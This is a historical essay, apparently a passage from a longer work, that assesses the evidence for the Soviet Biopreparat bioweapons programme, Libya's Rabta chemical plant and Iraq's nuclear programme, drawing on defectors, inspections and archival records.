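The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At about the same time, its leaders secretly decided to expand their existing biological weapons programme, according to Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. In 1973 they created Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes and factories. Many of its sites did make medicines and veterinary products. But the Defence Ministry funded Biopreparat, provided most of its staff and supervised its work, writes Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Christopher Davis (1999), one of the British intelligence officers who debriefed Pasechnik, estimates in *Nuclear Blindness* that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites.

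Every secret activity had a cover story, which the Soviet authorities called a legend. Local officials who asked what an institute did were told that it worked on defence against germ weapons and that the details were therefore secret. The scientists were deceived too. Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred of them, describes four levels of clearance. At the second level, scientists were told that their work had a military use, but only as a defence against an American programme. They learned that it was offensive only at the third. Few knew everything their own institute did, so even an honest defector could usually describe only a small part of the programme.

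### What Western agencies suspected

Accounts differ on how much the West knew before Pasechnik defected. An opinion article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) says the CIA missed the programme. Davis disagrees. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an American television interview, he says that by the mid-to-late 1980s his staff firmly believed there was a substantial secret programme. He says they knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about weapons. In *The Trilateral Agreement*, David Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who later inspected the Soviet sites, also recalls an impressive catalogue of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but adds that only Pasechnik's defection got the attention of senior policymakers.

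Both men worked for the British government and had some interest in showing that its experts had been right. But their account fits with the government's failure to act, because the specialists suspected a programme but could not persuade the people they worked for. Davis complains that Western governments closed intelligence desks after 1972, and that in 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

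Photographs could not settle the question of Soviet biological weapons as they had with missiles, because a laboratory that studies plague to make a vaccine looks much like one that studies it to make a weapon.

The specialists' case also had weaknesses. Davis lists events in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia among the reasons for concern in the 1980s, but the accusations of toxin use there had already made academic critics distrustful. Many people also had a much worse reason for doubt. They believed that the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 because they did not work, and concluded that the Soviet Union would not bother with them. According to Davis, the American weapons had worked well.

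### Pasechnik's account

Published accounts disagree on how Pasechnik defected. Zilinskas writes that Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris while visiting France, and that British intelligence verified his identity within hours and flew him to England. The journalist Mark Urban, who interviewed Pasechnik, reports in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993) that he defected during a business trip to Britain.

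Checking the defector's identity showed only that he had held the job he claimed. British officials then questioned him for months about what he knew, and the debriefing continued for several years. They brought in the Americans early. Kelly writes that other intelligence was invaluable in judging his credibility, and both governments had satellite images of some of the places he described.

Pasechnik told Urban that he accepted the offer of his own institute in 1975 without knowing its purpose, which he learned later from top-secret documents. The institute worked to make germs more effective as weapons. Because it was in the middle of a city, it used harmless vaccine strains, while a remote site at Obolensk, south of Moscow, handled the dangerous ones. A laboratory at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses, and the military ran tests on animals on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea.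 From 1985 his institute worked intensively on plague to produce a strain resistant to antibiotics. He said he defected because this work disgusted him.

Davis was most alarmed to learn that much of the programme was strategic, meaning that the Soviet Union intended the weapons for distant cities as well as battlefields. He remembers his heart sinking when he read the first message about it.

Pasechnik also said things that made the programme sound less dangerous. He told Urban that scientists had not succeeded in making the resistant plague by the time he left. He doubted that the germ-filled shells would have been useful in battle, since the fighting might be over before anyone fell ill. A defector who wanted to impress his hosts had little reason to volunteer either point, so both are evidence, though not proof, that he was truthful.

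### A private protest

When President George Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in Malta in December 1989, he did not mention Pasechnik's reports. The British and American ambassadors in Moscow made the first formal protest on 14 May 1990, when they told the Foreign Ministry that their governments had information about a large secret programme.

Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept papers that later became available and show what happened on the Soviet side. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises them. In January 1990, before the protest, the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew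 the proposal, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

The day after the ambassadors' protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the subject with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, who said he did not think the allegation could be true but would check. Bush raised it privately with Gorbachev in June. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's reply to Baker, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

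These papers are unusually good evidence, because the officials who wrote them were trying to protect the secret and had no wish to help Pasechnik. They are less clear about Gorbachev. Zaikov's letter shows that Gorbachev knew some details by 15 May 1990, but Hoffman considers his earlier role uncertain. Zilinskas writes that Gorbachev approved a gradual reduction of the programme in 1987. Smithson, who relies partly on Alibek's memoir, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan to expand it that year.

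### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev eventually invited a British and American team to visit Biopreparat. The two governments chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well, including his own, so the visits would test his account. But negotiating the terms took months, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean the buildings and rehearse their explanations.

The team spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in January 1991. Their hosts allowed no video, insisted on taking any photographs themselves and used up much of the time with speeches. At Obolensk the hosts closed the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, claiming a quarantine. Davis entered a steel chamber that was dark because the light supposedly did not work. When a colleague handed him a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go for several minutes. Davis took heavy dents in the inner door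 as signs of explosive tests, but his hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

At Koltsovo a member of the technical staff admitted that the institute worked on smallpox. An international agreement allowed only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta to hold the virus. Senior officials contradicted the admission, and Davis's group had to wait for about an hour, apparently while their hosts telephoned for instructions. In Leningrad the staff said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines were for grinding salt.

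None of this proved that anyone had made a weapon. Kelly, who took part in all the visits, admits that they produced no "smoking gun" and that the sites could have served peaceful purposes. But the equipment was where Pasechnik had said it would be, and the explanations for it were poor. An honest vaccine institute might keep visitors out of some rooms for fear of infection or commercial spying, but it would have less reason to deny work that its own staff had just described.

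### Alibek, Yeltsin and the trilateral agreement

The Soviet Union demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. They saw rusting equipment and derelict buildings from the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviet side nevertheless claimed that the United States was keeping its weapons plants in reserve.

Alibek had been on the Soviet side during these exchanges. As first deputy director of Biopreparat since 1988, he had a much wider view of the organisation than Pasechnik, who had run one institute. After Alibek defected in 1992, William Patrick, a veteran of the abandoned American weapons programme, helped to debrief him, as a NOVA interview recounts. Alibek confirmed that the Soviet side had organised the deception of January 1991. His evidence added to Pasechnik's because he had taken part in the cover-up himself.

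By then Boris Yeltsin had replaced Gorbachev. Early in 1992 he told British leaders that he had discovered a continuing weapons programme and would try to close it, and in April he banned all such work. Russian officials later confirmed in a declaration to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place at several institutes, including those at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. They maintained that it had all stopped on the day of Yeltsin's ban.

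The British and American governments did not believe this. In August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, his American counterpart, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the programme were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. In the letter, which Urban obtained, they wrote that work was under way to allow industrial production of a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics. Pasechnik could not confirm this because that research was still unfinished when he left in 1989. Kelly attributes the complaint to new information from a defector, but neither government published that information.

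In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia reached the trilateral agreement, in which Russia promised to open any non-military biological site to visits at any time and to supply information about its past programme. The first result was a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute that November, where the British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left frustrated.

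Teams made four more site visits in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, including a return to Obolensk. At the other three sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in reinforced buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. But Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and its account of its past programme fell well short of what the other two governments had expected. The process faded out after April 1996, when the US government did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister.

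Western companies had also come to dislike the arrangement. Russia was entitled to visit sites in the United States and Britain, and it chose two belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the whole treaty.

### Stepnogorsk and Vozrozhdeniye

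The most direct physical evidence came from Kazakhstan, where Alibek had once managed a large Biopreparat factory at Stepnogorsk. Kazakhstan became independent in December 1991 and had little reason to keep Moscow's secrets. In 1995 it let American officials into the factory, where they found fermenters several storeys high and bunkers for filling weapons. Hoffman describes the factory as prepared to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order.

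Stepnogorsk therefore confirmed that the Soviet Union could produce biological weapons, but a factory built for wartime production may make very little in peacetime. Estimating its output by multiplying its capacity by its years of operation would repeat the error in the invented case of Varda.

Vozrozhdeniye, the test island that Pasechnik had described, belonged to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after 1991. American scientists took soil from burial pits there in the 1990s and found living anthrax spores. General Yevstigneyev, who had headed the military side of the programme, partly confirmed the testing in the same 1998 interview in which he denied the Sverdlovsk leak. He said his men had built copies of small American bombs and taken them to an island in the Aral Sea to see what kind of cloud they formed, and he called this defensive research. A defensive test needs only a small amount of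 anthrax, so pits full of it are hard to explain as defensive research, but the spores alone do not show how much the army had buried.

### Sorting the defectors' claims

Much of what Pasechnik and Alibek said is now well established. Biopreparat existed largely to develop biological weapons, it continued this work after the treaty came into force in 1975, and Soviet leaders organised a campaign to hide it. The evidence comes from the site visits, the factory in Kazakhstan, Katayev's papers, Yeltsin's admission and the testimony of other insiders. One of these insiders, the scientist Igor Domaradskij, stayed in Russia and published a memoir in 1995. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), an archival history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, collects much of this evidence, and Smithson draws on it for the decisions of the early 1970s. The people who supplied the evidence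 had different motives and mostly did not rely on one another. By contrast, nobody had verified the account of the Iraqi defector known as Curveball when Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations in 2003.

The most important claim that rests on testimony alone is the size of the stockpile. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told a committee of Congress that the Soviet Union had stored hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of plague and smallpox. He also said, in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, that the weapons were at Defence Ministry sites. No foreign inspector has entered those sites, and Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the ministry had yet spoken truthfully about its programme. Alibek's job gave him good reason to know the figures, but the stores belonged to another organisation. Davis's statement that missiles with plague warheads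 were available for launch before 1985 also calls for caution, because he gives no evidence for it.

Estimates of the workforce are also less certain than they look. Urban gives Biopreparat 25,000 employees, Alibek about 32,000, and Davis at least 50,000. Some of the difference may depend on whether they counted garages and workshops. Alibek told Congress that over 60,000 people worked in the whole programme, and Smithson gives about 65,000. But she cites his memoir among her sources, so her figure does not independently confirm his.

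Alibek's best-known disputed claim is that Soviet scientists combined smallpox with a second virus in the late 1980s. The director of the Koltsovo institute, Lev Sandakhchiev, admitted only that his staff had made such combinations with the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Russian critics asked why anyone would alter smallpox when it was already terrifying enough. Alibek answered that a hybrid could defeat existing vaccines and treatments or make the disease worse, which explains why the military might have wanted one but does not show that anyone succeeded in making it.

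Sandakhchiev's admission gives Alibek some support, because Alibek had said that the scientists practised first on relatives of smallpox, and the vaccine virus is one of these. The research programme Alibek described was therefore probably real, but the finished hybrid remains unconfirmed. Davis, who generally believed the worst about Soviet work, told Frontline that the hybrid was "probably at the edge" of what the programme was doing.

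Alibek also suspected that Russia was still working on weapons in 1998, because its military sites remained closed and its officials had gone back to denying parts of the old programme. CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) supports him on the denials. It describes how officers who had run the programme began reviving old Soviet propaganda that year. Yevstigneyev, for instance, suggested that a foreign military laboratory had created AIDS.

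Alibek's third argument was that Russian scientists were publishing research that matched a plan he had once overseen for hiding weapons work behind vaccine studies. This is weaker evidence, because genuine vaccine research would produce similar papers. He acknowledged that each study had a possible peaceful explanation and that he could not be certain what the Russian government intended. His inside knowledge had also ended by 1992. Western experts had better access, but Kelly reports that some of them thought the programme was still operating while others thought it was dormant or beyond revival. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) records that the American government declined in April 2002 to certify that Russia was obeying the treaty, but that decision did not settle the question.

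Alibek was least reliable on events he knew only secondhand. He told Congress that an outbreak of tularemia, a disease spread by rodents, among German troops in 1942 was "very likely" the result of a Soviet attack. He was born eight years later and presented this as his own analysis. Eric Croddy and Sarka Krcalova argued in 2001 that natural causes explain the outbreak better. By 1998 Alibek was also managing a programme at Battelle, an American research contractor, so he had a professional interest in people taking the threat seriously, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't make them false.

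### What secrecy gained and cost

The public did not learn who Pasechnik was until more than three years after he defected. Urban named him in *The Spectator* in January 1993, though Zilinskas says a newspaper article first identified him publicly in 1994.

Keeping his name secret hid little from Moscow. According to Hoffman, Soviet officials realised soon after he vanished that he could expose them, and they began preparing for questions. The secrecy may have protected him from reprisals, but its main benefit was probably diplomatic, because Gorbachev could invite inspectors without first publicly admitting that his government had broken a treaty. Davis says both Western governments promised not to criticise the Soviet Union publicly if it dealt with the problem. They were also negotiating with Gorbachev over the future of Germany and did not want to weaken him, or later Yeltsin.

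This approach got inspectors into buildings that no foreigner had seen, which a public accusation might not have done. But it did not produce a full confession, and it let Soviet leaders lie in private with few consequences. The military laboratories stayed closed under both Gorbachev and Yeltsin. Public accusations might not have opened them either, since years of accusations over Sverdlovsk had produced only the story about tainted meat.

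Other people kept making decisions without the evidence. In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to declare their past weapons work to each other. Most of them presumably did not know that Britain and the United States had a witness to a huge violation by the Soviet Union, one of the three governments with special responsibility for the treaty. Scientists who doubted the American charges about Sverdlovsk could not question the witness either. Alibek writes in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that most of what he told American officials had never become public. Kelly wrote in 2002 that the inspectors' reports were the only records of the visits and were still classified.

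## Libya's chemical plant at Rabta, 1988–2004

In the mid-1980s the Libyan government began building a large chemical works in the desert at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. It called the works Pharma 150 and said it would make medicines. Photographs could not show whether this was true, just as they could not show whether a Soviet laboratory made vaccines or weapons. In 1988 the United States accused Libya of building the plant to make mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and possibly sarin, a nerve agent. The accusation was correct, though some estimates of how much gas the plant could make were far too high. Much of the best evidence came from the business papers of West German companies.

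### What Washington said and what it kept back

In December 1988, State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley said that Libya was "on the verge of full-scale production" (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988). The same week, President Reagan told a television interviewer that he had not decided whether to use force. He first wanted "to pin down completely" what the plant was (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

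Officials mostly gave the public arguments instead of evidence. *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, joking that Libya had built "the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world", a reference to the anti-aircraft missiles around it. The missiles were weak evidence that the plant made chemical weapons, because American aircraft had bombed Libya in 1986 and the Libyans had reason to defend any large factory.

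Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the plant had Japanese machinery for making artillery shells, and that foreign technicians who had worked there had confirmed parts of the American account. But officials would not say how they knew that Libya had just moved equipment off the site. They said that making sarin corrodes even glass-lined pipes, so a buyer of high-nickel alloys might be planning to make it. They would not say whether Libya had bought any of these alloys.

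Satellite pictures could not settle whether Rabta was a chemical weapons plant. Tall ventilation stacks and large air filters had been signs of such a plant ten years earlier, but by 1988 ordinary factories had them too, because rules on pollution and workers' safety had become stricter. Analysts had to look at many features together, including some inside the buildings.

Washington showed more of its evidence to governments that mattered more to it. In January 1989, Secretary of State George Shultz spent about ten minutes taking the Soviet foreign minister through the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise to Investigate U.S. Stand on Libyan Plant, Shultz Says* reports that it included intelligence new to Moscow. Mauritania received only talking points. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Mauritania to the Department of State* (1988) describes how a Mauritanian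 official asked whether Washington knew that Libya had denied the charge. US diplomats told him that the United States had evidence, but they thought he was not convinced and asked Washington for more to show him.

### Libya's offer of a visit

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, offered to allow a single international inspection of the plant, but Washington refused. According to JTA's *U.S. Rebuffs Libyan Offer for Chemical Plant Inspection*, Oakley objected that Gaddafi would choose the date and that his staff could easily make a weapons plant look like a drug or fertiliser factory.

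This objection was sound, especially for Rabta. American and German experts agreed privately on 12 January 1989 that the plant had not begun production, so inspectors might have found no traces of gas even if it was built to make weapons. They also agreed that Libya could not finish the plant or repair recent damage to it without foreign help. These conclusions fit poorly with Oakley's claim, three weeks earlier, that full-scale production was about to begin.

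Repeated visits at short notice would have been a better test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects Kadafi Offer of One-Time Chemical Plant Inspection*, the State Department seemed willing to discuss regular inspections. But Libya told the West German ambassador it would accept only controls that applied equally to every country, and no such system existed for chemical plants until 1997.

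### What West German officials knew

On 1 January 1989 the *New York Times* reported German involvement in Rabta on its front page. The main company was Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical firm in Lahr run by Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen. The West German government at first said it had no evidence that German firms had broken the law.

That answer was narrowly defensible but misleading. German law let companies export the know-how for a chemical plant without a licence and let German engineers help build a poison gas factory abroad. Officials could therefore have good reason to think Germans were building the plant but no proof of a crime. The Foreign Ministry had already drafted such an answer in November 1988 for the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, to use in Washington.

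The West German parliament demanded to know what the government had known and when. The government's report of February 1989 gave a dated list of warnings, many of them from the BND, the foreign intelligence service. The government disclosed the contents of classified papers for the first time, accepting that hostile intelligence services might learn how the BND worked. It now judged that Libya had intended Rabta for chemical weapons from the start.

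In the earliest listed report, from April 1980, the BND said that Libya was apparently developing a chemical weapons plant with the help of unnamed East and West German experts. Jesse Helms, an American senator, counted 24 positive BND reports before the story became front-page news and concluded that the Germans "knew a lot and they knew it early" (*Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, 1989).

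Some of the reports were wrong, so officials knew less than the number of reports suggests. In 1983 the BND said that a mustard gas plant, probably at Abu Kammash on the coast, had been running since late 1981. In 1986 it placed the suspected plant at a nuclear research centre at Tajura instead. It could not confirm the Tajura location, and in October 1988 it withdrew the Abu Kammash one. The reports were right that Libya wanted chemical weapons, but an official who acted on them would have watched the wrong sites.

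A much better warning came from the West German embassy in Moscow on 5 July 1985. (Helms's English summary dates it a year too early, which makes Bonn look slower than it was.) The embassy had heard that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project, that a state-owned German company was involved and that the real destination might be Libya. All of this proved correct. The project had made the source suspicious, partly because the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones. The BND correctly replied that glass pipes were no sign of poison gas production, but it had nothing else to add on the tip.

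The export licensing office checked its files, then checked again in 1988, and both times found no licence applications from Imhausen. These checks had little value, because a company hiding the destination of its goods would be unlikely to apply for a licence to send them there.

In June 1987 an allied service told the BND that a plant near Rabta was almost finished. By August the BND had a picture from a commercial French satellite and thought it highly probable that the new site was the gas factory. The picture did not show who had supplied the plant. As late as January 1988 the BND believed that Japanese, Koreans, Poles and East Germans had helped to build it but that no West German firm had.

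The United States named Imhausen in an informal note in May 1988. The Germans asked for details and received none. Chancellor Helmut Kohl first heard of the firm's possible role on 20 October, and the director of the CIA briefed him in Washington on 15 November. Helms blamed a policy of protecting exporters. The record could also have a more ordinary explanation: each office passed on a vague warning and waited for someone else to supply proof. Neither explanation excuses the failure to investigate Imhausen properly before 1988.

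### The company's papers and the trial

Secrecy then hindered a prosecution. The BND told ministers in November that its information was reliable but that no court could use it, because the BND had to protect its sources. In December German officials asked the visiting American experts for their written analysis and whether the responsible analyst could testify before a German court. The Americans promised an answer by 10 January, but at the meeting in Washington on 12 January they produced no documents that gave investigators direct leads.

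Investigators needed evidence they could use openly. An informant gave them boxes of papers from IBI, a company run by the Iraqi-born businessman Ihsan Barbouti, which had handled purchasing for Rabta. The useful papers included Imhausen's letters, building plans, and a telex about a shipment to Libya of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas.

BND analysts found features in the plans that no satellite could photograph: airtight doors and windows, gas-proof walls between the production area and the control room, and pipes with unusually strong protection against corrosion. The plant was also too big for the two medicines it was supposed to make. Plans for a neighbouring metalworks showed equipment for making hollow objects, probably shells and bombs. Each feature might have had an innocent explanation, but a medicine factory would have had no use for a shell works designed alongside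 it.

Customs auditors who examined Imhausen's accounts in January 1989 found that it had sold plans and know-how to Pen Tsao, a company in Hong Kong, under a 1984 contract for 32.4 million marks. This did not immediately prove a crime, because the auditors found no evidence that anything had gone on to Libya. But Pen Tsao belonged to the Imhausen group, so Imhausen had in effect been selling to itself. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* adds that other German suppliers claimed they had believed the plant was for Hong Kong.

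Newspapers both harmed and helped the investigation. After the *New York Times* wrote about Libyan chemical weapons in December 1987, Imhausen staff moved documents abroad, according to information that reached the BND. A year later, the prospect of more articles persuaded the Finance Ministry to stop working covertly and send in the auditors. Prosecutors opened a formal case on 13 January 1989 and took away about 75 boxes of papers on 25 January. *Stern* had just reported that an Imhausen manager had talked to investigators, according to McCartney's summary in the *Washington Post*. The manager said a subsidiary of Salzgitter, a state-controlled steel group, had sold the blueprints knowing that the plant was for Libya and would make highly toxic substances.

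In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison for illegal exports and tax evasion. He had reportedly confessed, and some of his colleagues later received lighter sentences. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* counts nearly 30 German companies in the operation, but many of their sales needed no licence at the time. The German parliament tightened the export laws after the affair.

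The trial was stronger confirmation than another intelligence report would have been, because the seized papers came from people who had strong reason to deny the charge, and the defendant's lawyers could challenge that evidence. The Americans had supplied the first detailed leads, but reading Imhausen's contracts did not require trusting American analysts. The papers could prove only what the firm had designed and supplied, not how much gas Libya would make with it.

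### The fire of March 1990

In early March 1990, the White House announced that Rabta was now producing limited quantities of chemical weapons (Los Angeles Times, 1990). On 14 March, a fire apparently destroyed the plant.

Libya almost certainly staged the fire at Rabta. The timing was suspicious, since a ruined factory would not be worth bombing, and the damage seems to have been slight. By the time the Los Angeles Times published *Kadafi Building Chemical Warfare Facility, U.S. Says*, American officials believed that the plant was still operating. The plant's later history fits this view. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (Javits, 2004), a cable from the American ambassador to the treaty's inspection body, describes a proposed rule change that would let Libya convert Rabta to peaceful use. Libya had always claimed that the plant made medicines, and it now wanted to make them there.

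### What Libya declared

On 19 December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya renounced its chemical weapons and a nuclear programme it had bought abroad. It then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare their stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and destroy them.

OPCW's *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004) reports that Libya declared about 23 tonnes of mustard gas, one inactive production plant, two storage sites and no filled munitions. The plant was Rabta. OPCW's *Initial Inspection in Libya Completed* (2004) adds more than 1,300 tonnes of precursors, the chemicals used to make such weapons. Libya also declared over 3,500 empty bombs. These disclosures confirmed the central American claim that Libya had built Rabta to make chemical weapons and had made them there.

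A paper released by the US Department of Defense (1996) repeats Israeli reports that Rabta might make 42 tons of gas a day. At that rate, the plant would have needed about 13 hours to make all 23 tonnes that Libya declared. NTI cites a lower figure of 10,000 pounds a day, at which the plant would have needed five days. The BND's allied service had estimated one to three tonnes of sarin a day, but Libya declared no sarin.

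These figures described what the plant might produce at full rate with enough precursors and skilled staff. Libya's stock of precursors suggests that it had wanted to make far more gas than it did, so a high estimate of its ambitions had some basis.

Early estimates of Libya's actual output were more accurate than later ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite Its Peace Overtures, Libya Still Tied to Terrorists* reports an American estimate that Libya made up to 30 tons of mustard gas in 1989, which is close to the stock it later declared. By the mid-1990s the Pentagon claimed that Libya had made at least 100 tons of blister and nerve agents. That figure looks inflated, unless Libya had used, lost or hidden most of it.

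After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government told the OPCW about chemical weapons that his officials had kept out of Libya's 2004 declaration, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas. The OPCW had called the declaration complete and verified its accuracy, but its inspectors had counted only what Libya showed them. The hidden shells added little to the total amount of gas, but they contradicted the statement that Libya had no filled munitions. When Libya announced in 2014 that it had destroyed its usable weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat (2014) gave the declared stock as 25 tonnes of mustard gas and counted three production facilities instead of one. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* concludes that outsiders still do not know the programme's full extent.

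### The tunnels at Tarhuna

In 1996 American officials said that Libya was building a second plant inside a mountain at Tarhuna, south-east of Tripoli. According to intelligence estimates, the plant was 12 to 18 months from completion. Defense Secretary William Perry warned that the United States might attack it to prevent Libya from finishing it. The Independent reported that Egypt and France were sceptical. Gaddafi offered to admit international experts on conditions he would not specify.

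Trade again provided some evidence. Members of the German parliament asked the government about three Germans who had allegedly bought Siemens control systems between 1990 and 1993 and sent them to Libya. The Bundestag paper containing their questions says the systems could be used to make poison gas in the Tarhuna tunnels. But such systems can run many kinds of factory, and tunnels have many uses, including storage and irrigation. Investigators had found plans for the inside of the buildings at Rabta, but nothing comparable about Tarhuna became public.

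Libya declared only one production plant in 2004, which is evidence against a second working factory, but the shells found after 2011 show that the declaration was not fully reliable. Libya may well have planned to make chemical weapons at Tarhuna, since it had already made them at Rabta and had reason to fear air attack. The claim that it was about to complete a plant at Tarhuna remains unconfirmed.

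## Iraq's nuclear programme and other underestimated weapons efforts

While the United States was accusing Libya over Rabta, Iraq was secretly trying to build nuclear weapons, and American intelligence had found only a small part of the effort. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a programme far larger than any government had described. Officials had understated it in public mainly because they had so little secret evidence.

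A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and enriching uranium is usually one of the slowest steps. A country can do it with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, or with large electromagnets, as the United States did during the Second World War. Iraq already had a small amount of highly enriched uranium, as fuel for research reactors supplied by France and the Soviet Union.

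### What officials believed in 1990

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year, but the buildings its inspectors visited took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information about any.

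American agencies did not know much more. DIA's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), prepared by the chairman of the agencies' atomic energy committee, lists only two nuclear sites known in 1989 and 1990: Tuwaitha and a phosphate works at Al Qaim that produced uranium as a by-product. According to a November 1989 National Intelligence Estimate, Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign technical help. The State Department and the Department of Energy dissented, saying the late 1990s at the earliest.

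In early 1990 Western authorities stopped Iraq from buying centrifuge parts from German and Swiss suppliers. A sting at Heathrow airport also intercepted capacitors, electrical parts well suited to setting off a nuclear weapon. The chairman considered these the first direct evidence that Iraq was designing one. But in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agencies expected no weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a later presidential inquiry into American intelligence, this was because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme.

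British intelligence expected a bomb sooner. The Iraq Inquiry, which examined Britain's part in the 2003 war, quotes a September 1990 assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises British ministers. The committee judged that, without significant outside help, Iraq would need at least three years to build a plant to produce bomb material and another year to make enough for one device, which meant late 1994 at the earliest. It thought Iraq might have enough for three or four weapons by 1995.

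Both governments also considered a shortcut, in which Iraq would seize its reactor fuel and put it in a bomb. The British committee thought Iraq could conceivably have an untested weapon by the end of 1990 "if and only if" several conditions were met, including advanced work on the firing system. The Americans thought Iraq had enough fuel for at least one device but probably not a finished design.

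The public heard mainly about the risk that Iraq would build a bomb quickly through a crash programme. At Thanksgiving President Bush told American troops in Saudi Arabia that every day brought Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, closer to a nuclear arsenal. Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* connects such warnings to a secret estimate, which reportedly said that Iraq could build a crude device this way in six months to a year. According to a newspaper report cited in the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Program*, the same estimate mentioned an Israeli claim that Iraq had already assembled a basic weapon.

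The Israeli claim, if the newspaper reported it correctly, was false. Iraq had begun a crash programme in August or September 1990, so the warning about one had a factual basis, even though it was also useful to a president preparing for war. But the people issuing the public warnings did not know about Iraq's much larger long-term effort, so the warnings left it out.

### What the inspectors found

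In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its nuclear-weapons work and let the IAEA inspect it. Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant, then listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the Al Qaim works. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, names seven important sites that Iraq left out.

The American agencies were also confident that little of Iraq's nuclear programme remained after the bombing. According to the chairman's notes, dated three weeks before the inspectors arrived, Iraq's ability to make a bomb with its own material "has been pushed back to the next century". That judgment depended on knowing what there had been to bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported that one centrifuge site, Furat, was untouched in the war because the Americans had taken it for a general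 industrial plant.

The first inspection team, in May, found Tuwaitha in ruins. Someone had stripped the buildings, burned records, and wrecked some areas further after the bombing. At Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. As soon as the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the wartime American bomb project then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. The evidence pointed to electromagnetic enrichment, and the discs turned out to be magnets used in the process.

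The second inspection team spent late June chasing the equipment. Guards kept the team out of one military camp for three days, by which time the equipment had gone. The team was then given a new location and arrived at another camp without warning, but was again refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove through village markets to catch up and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

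The photographs made denial difficult, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It had also planned a duplicate of the Tarmiya plant on a remote plateau. But Iraq still denied that any of this was for weapons.

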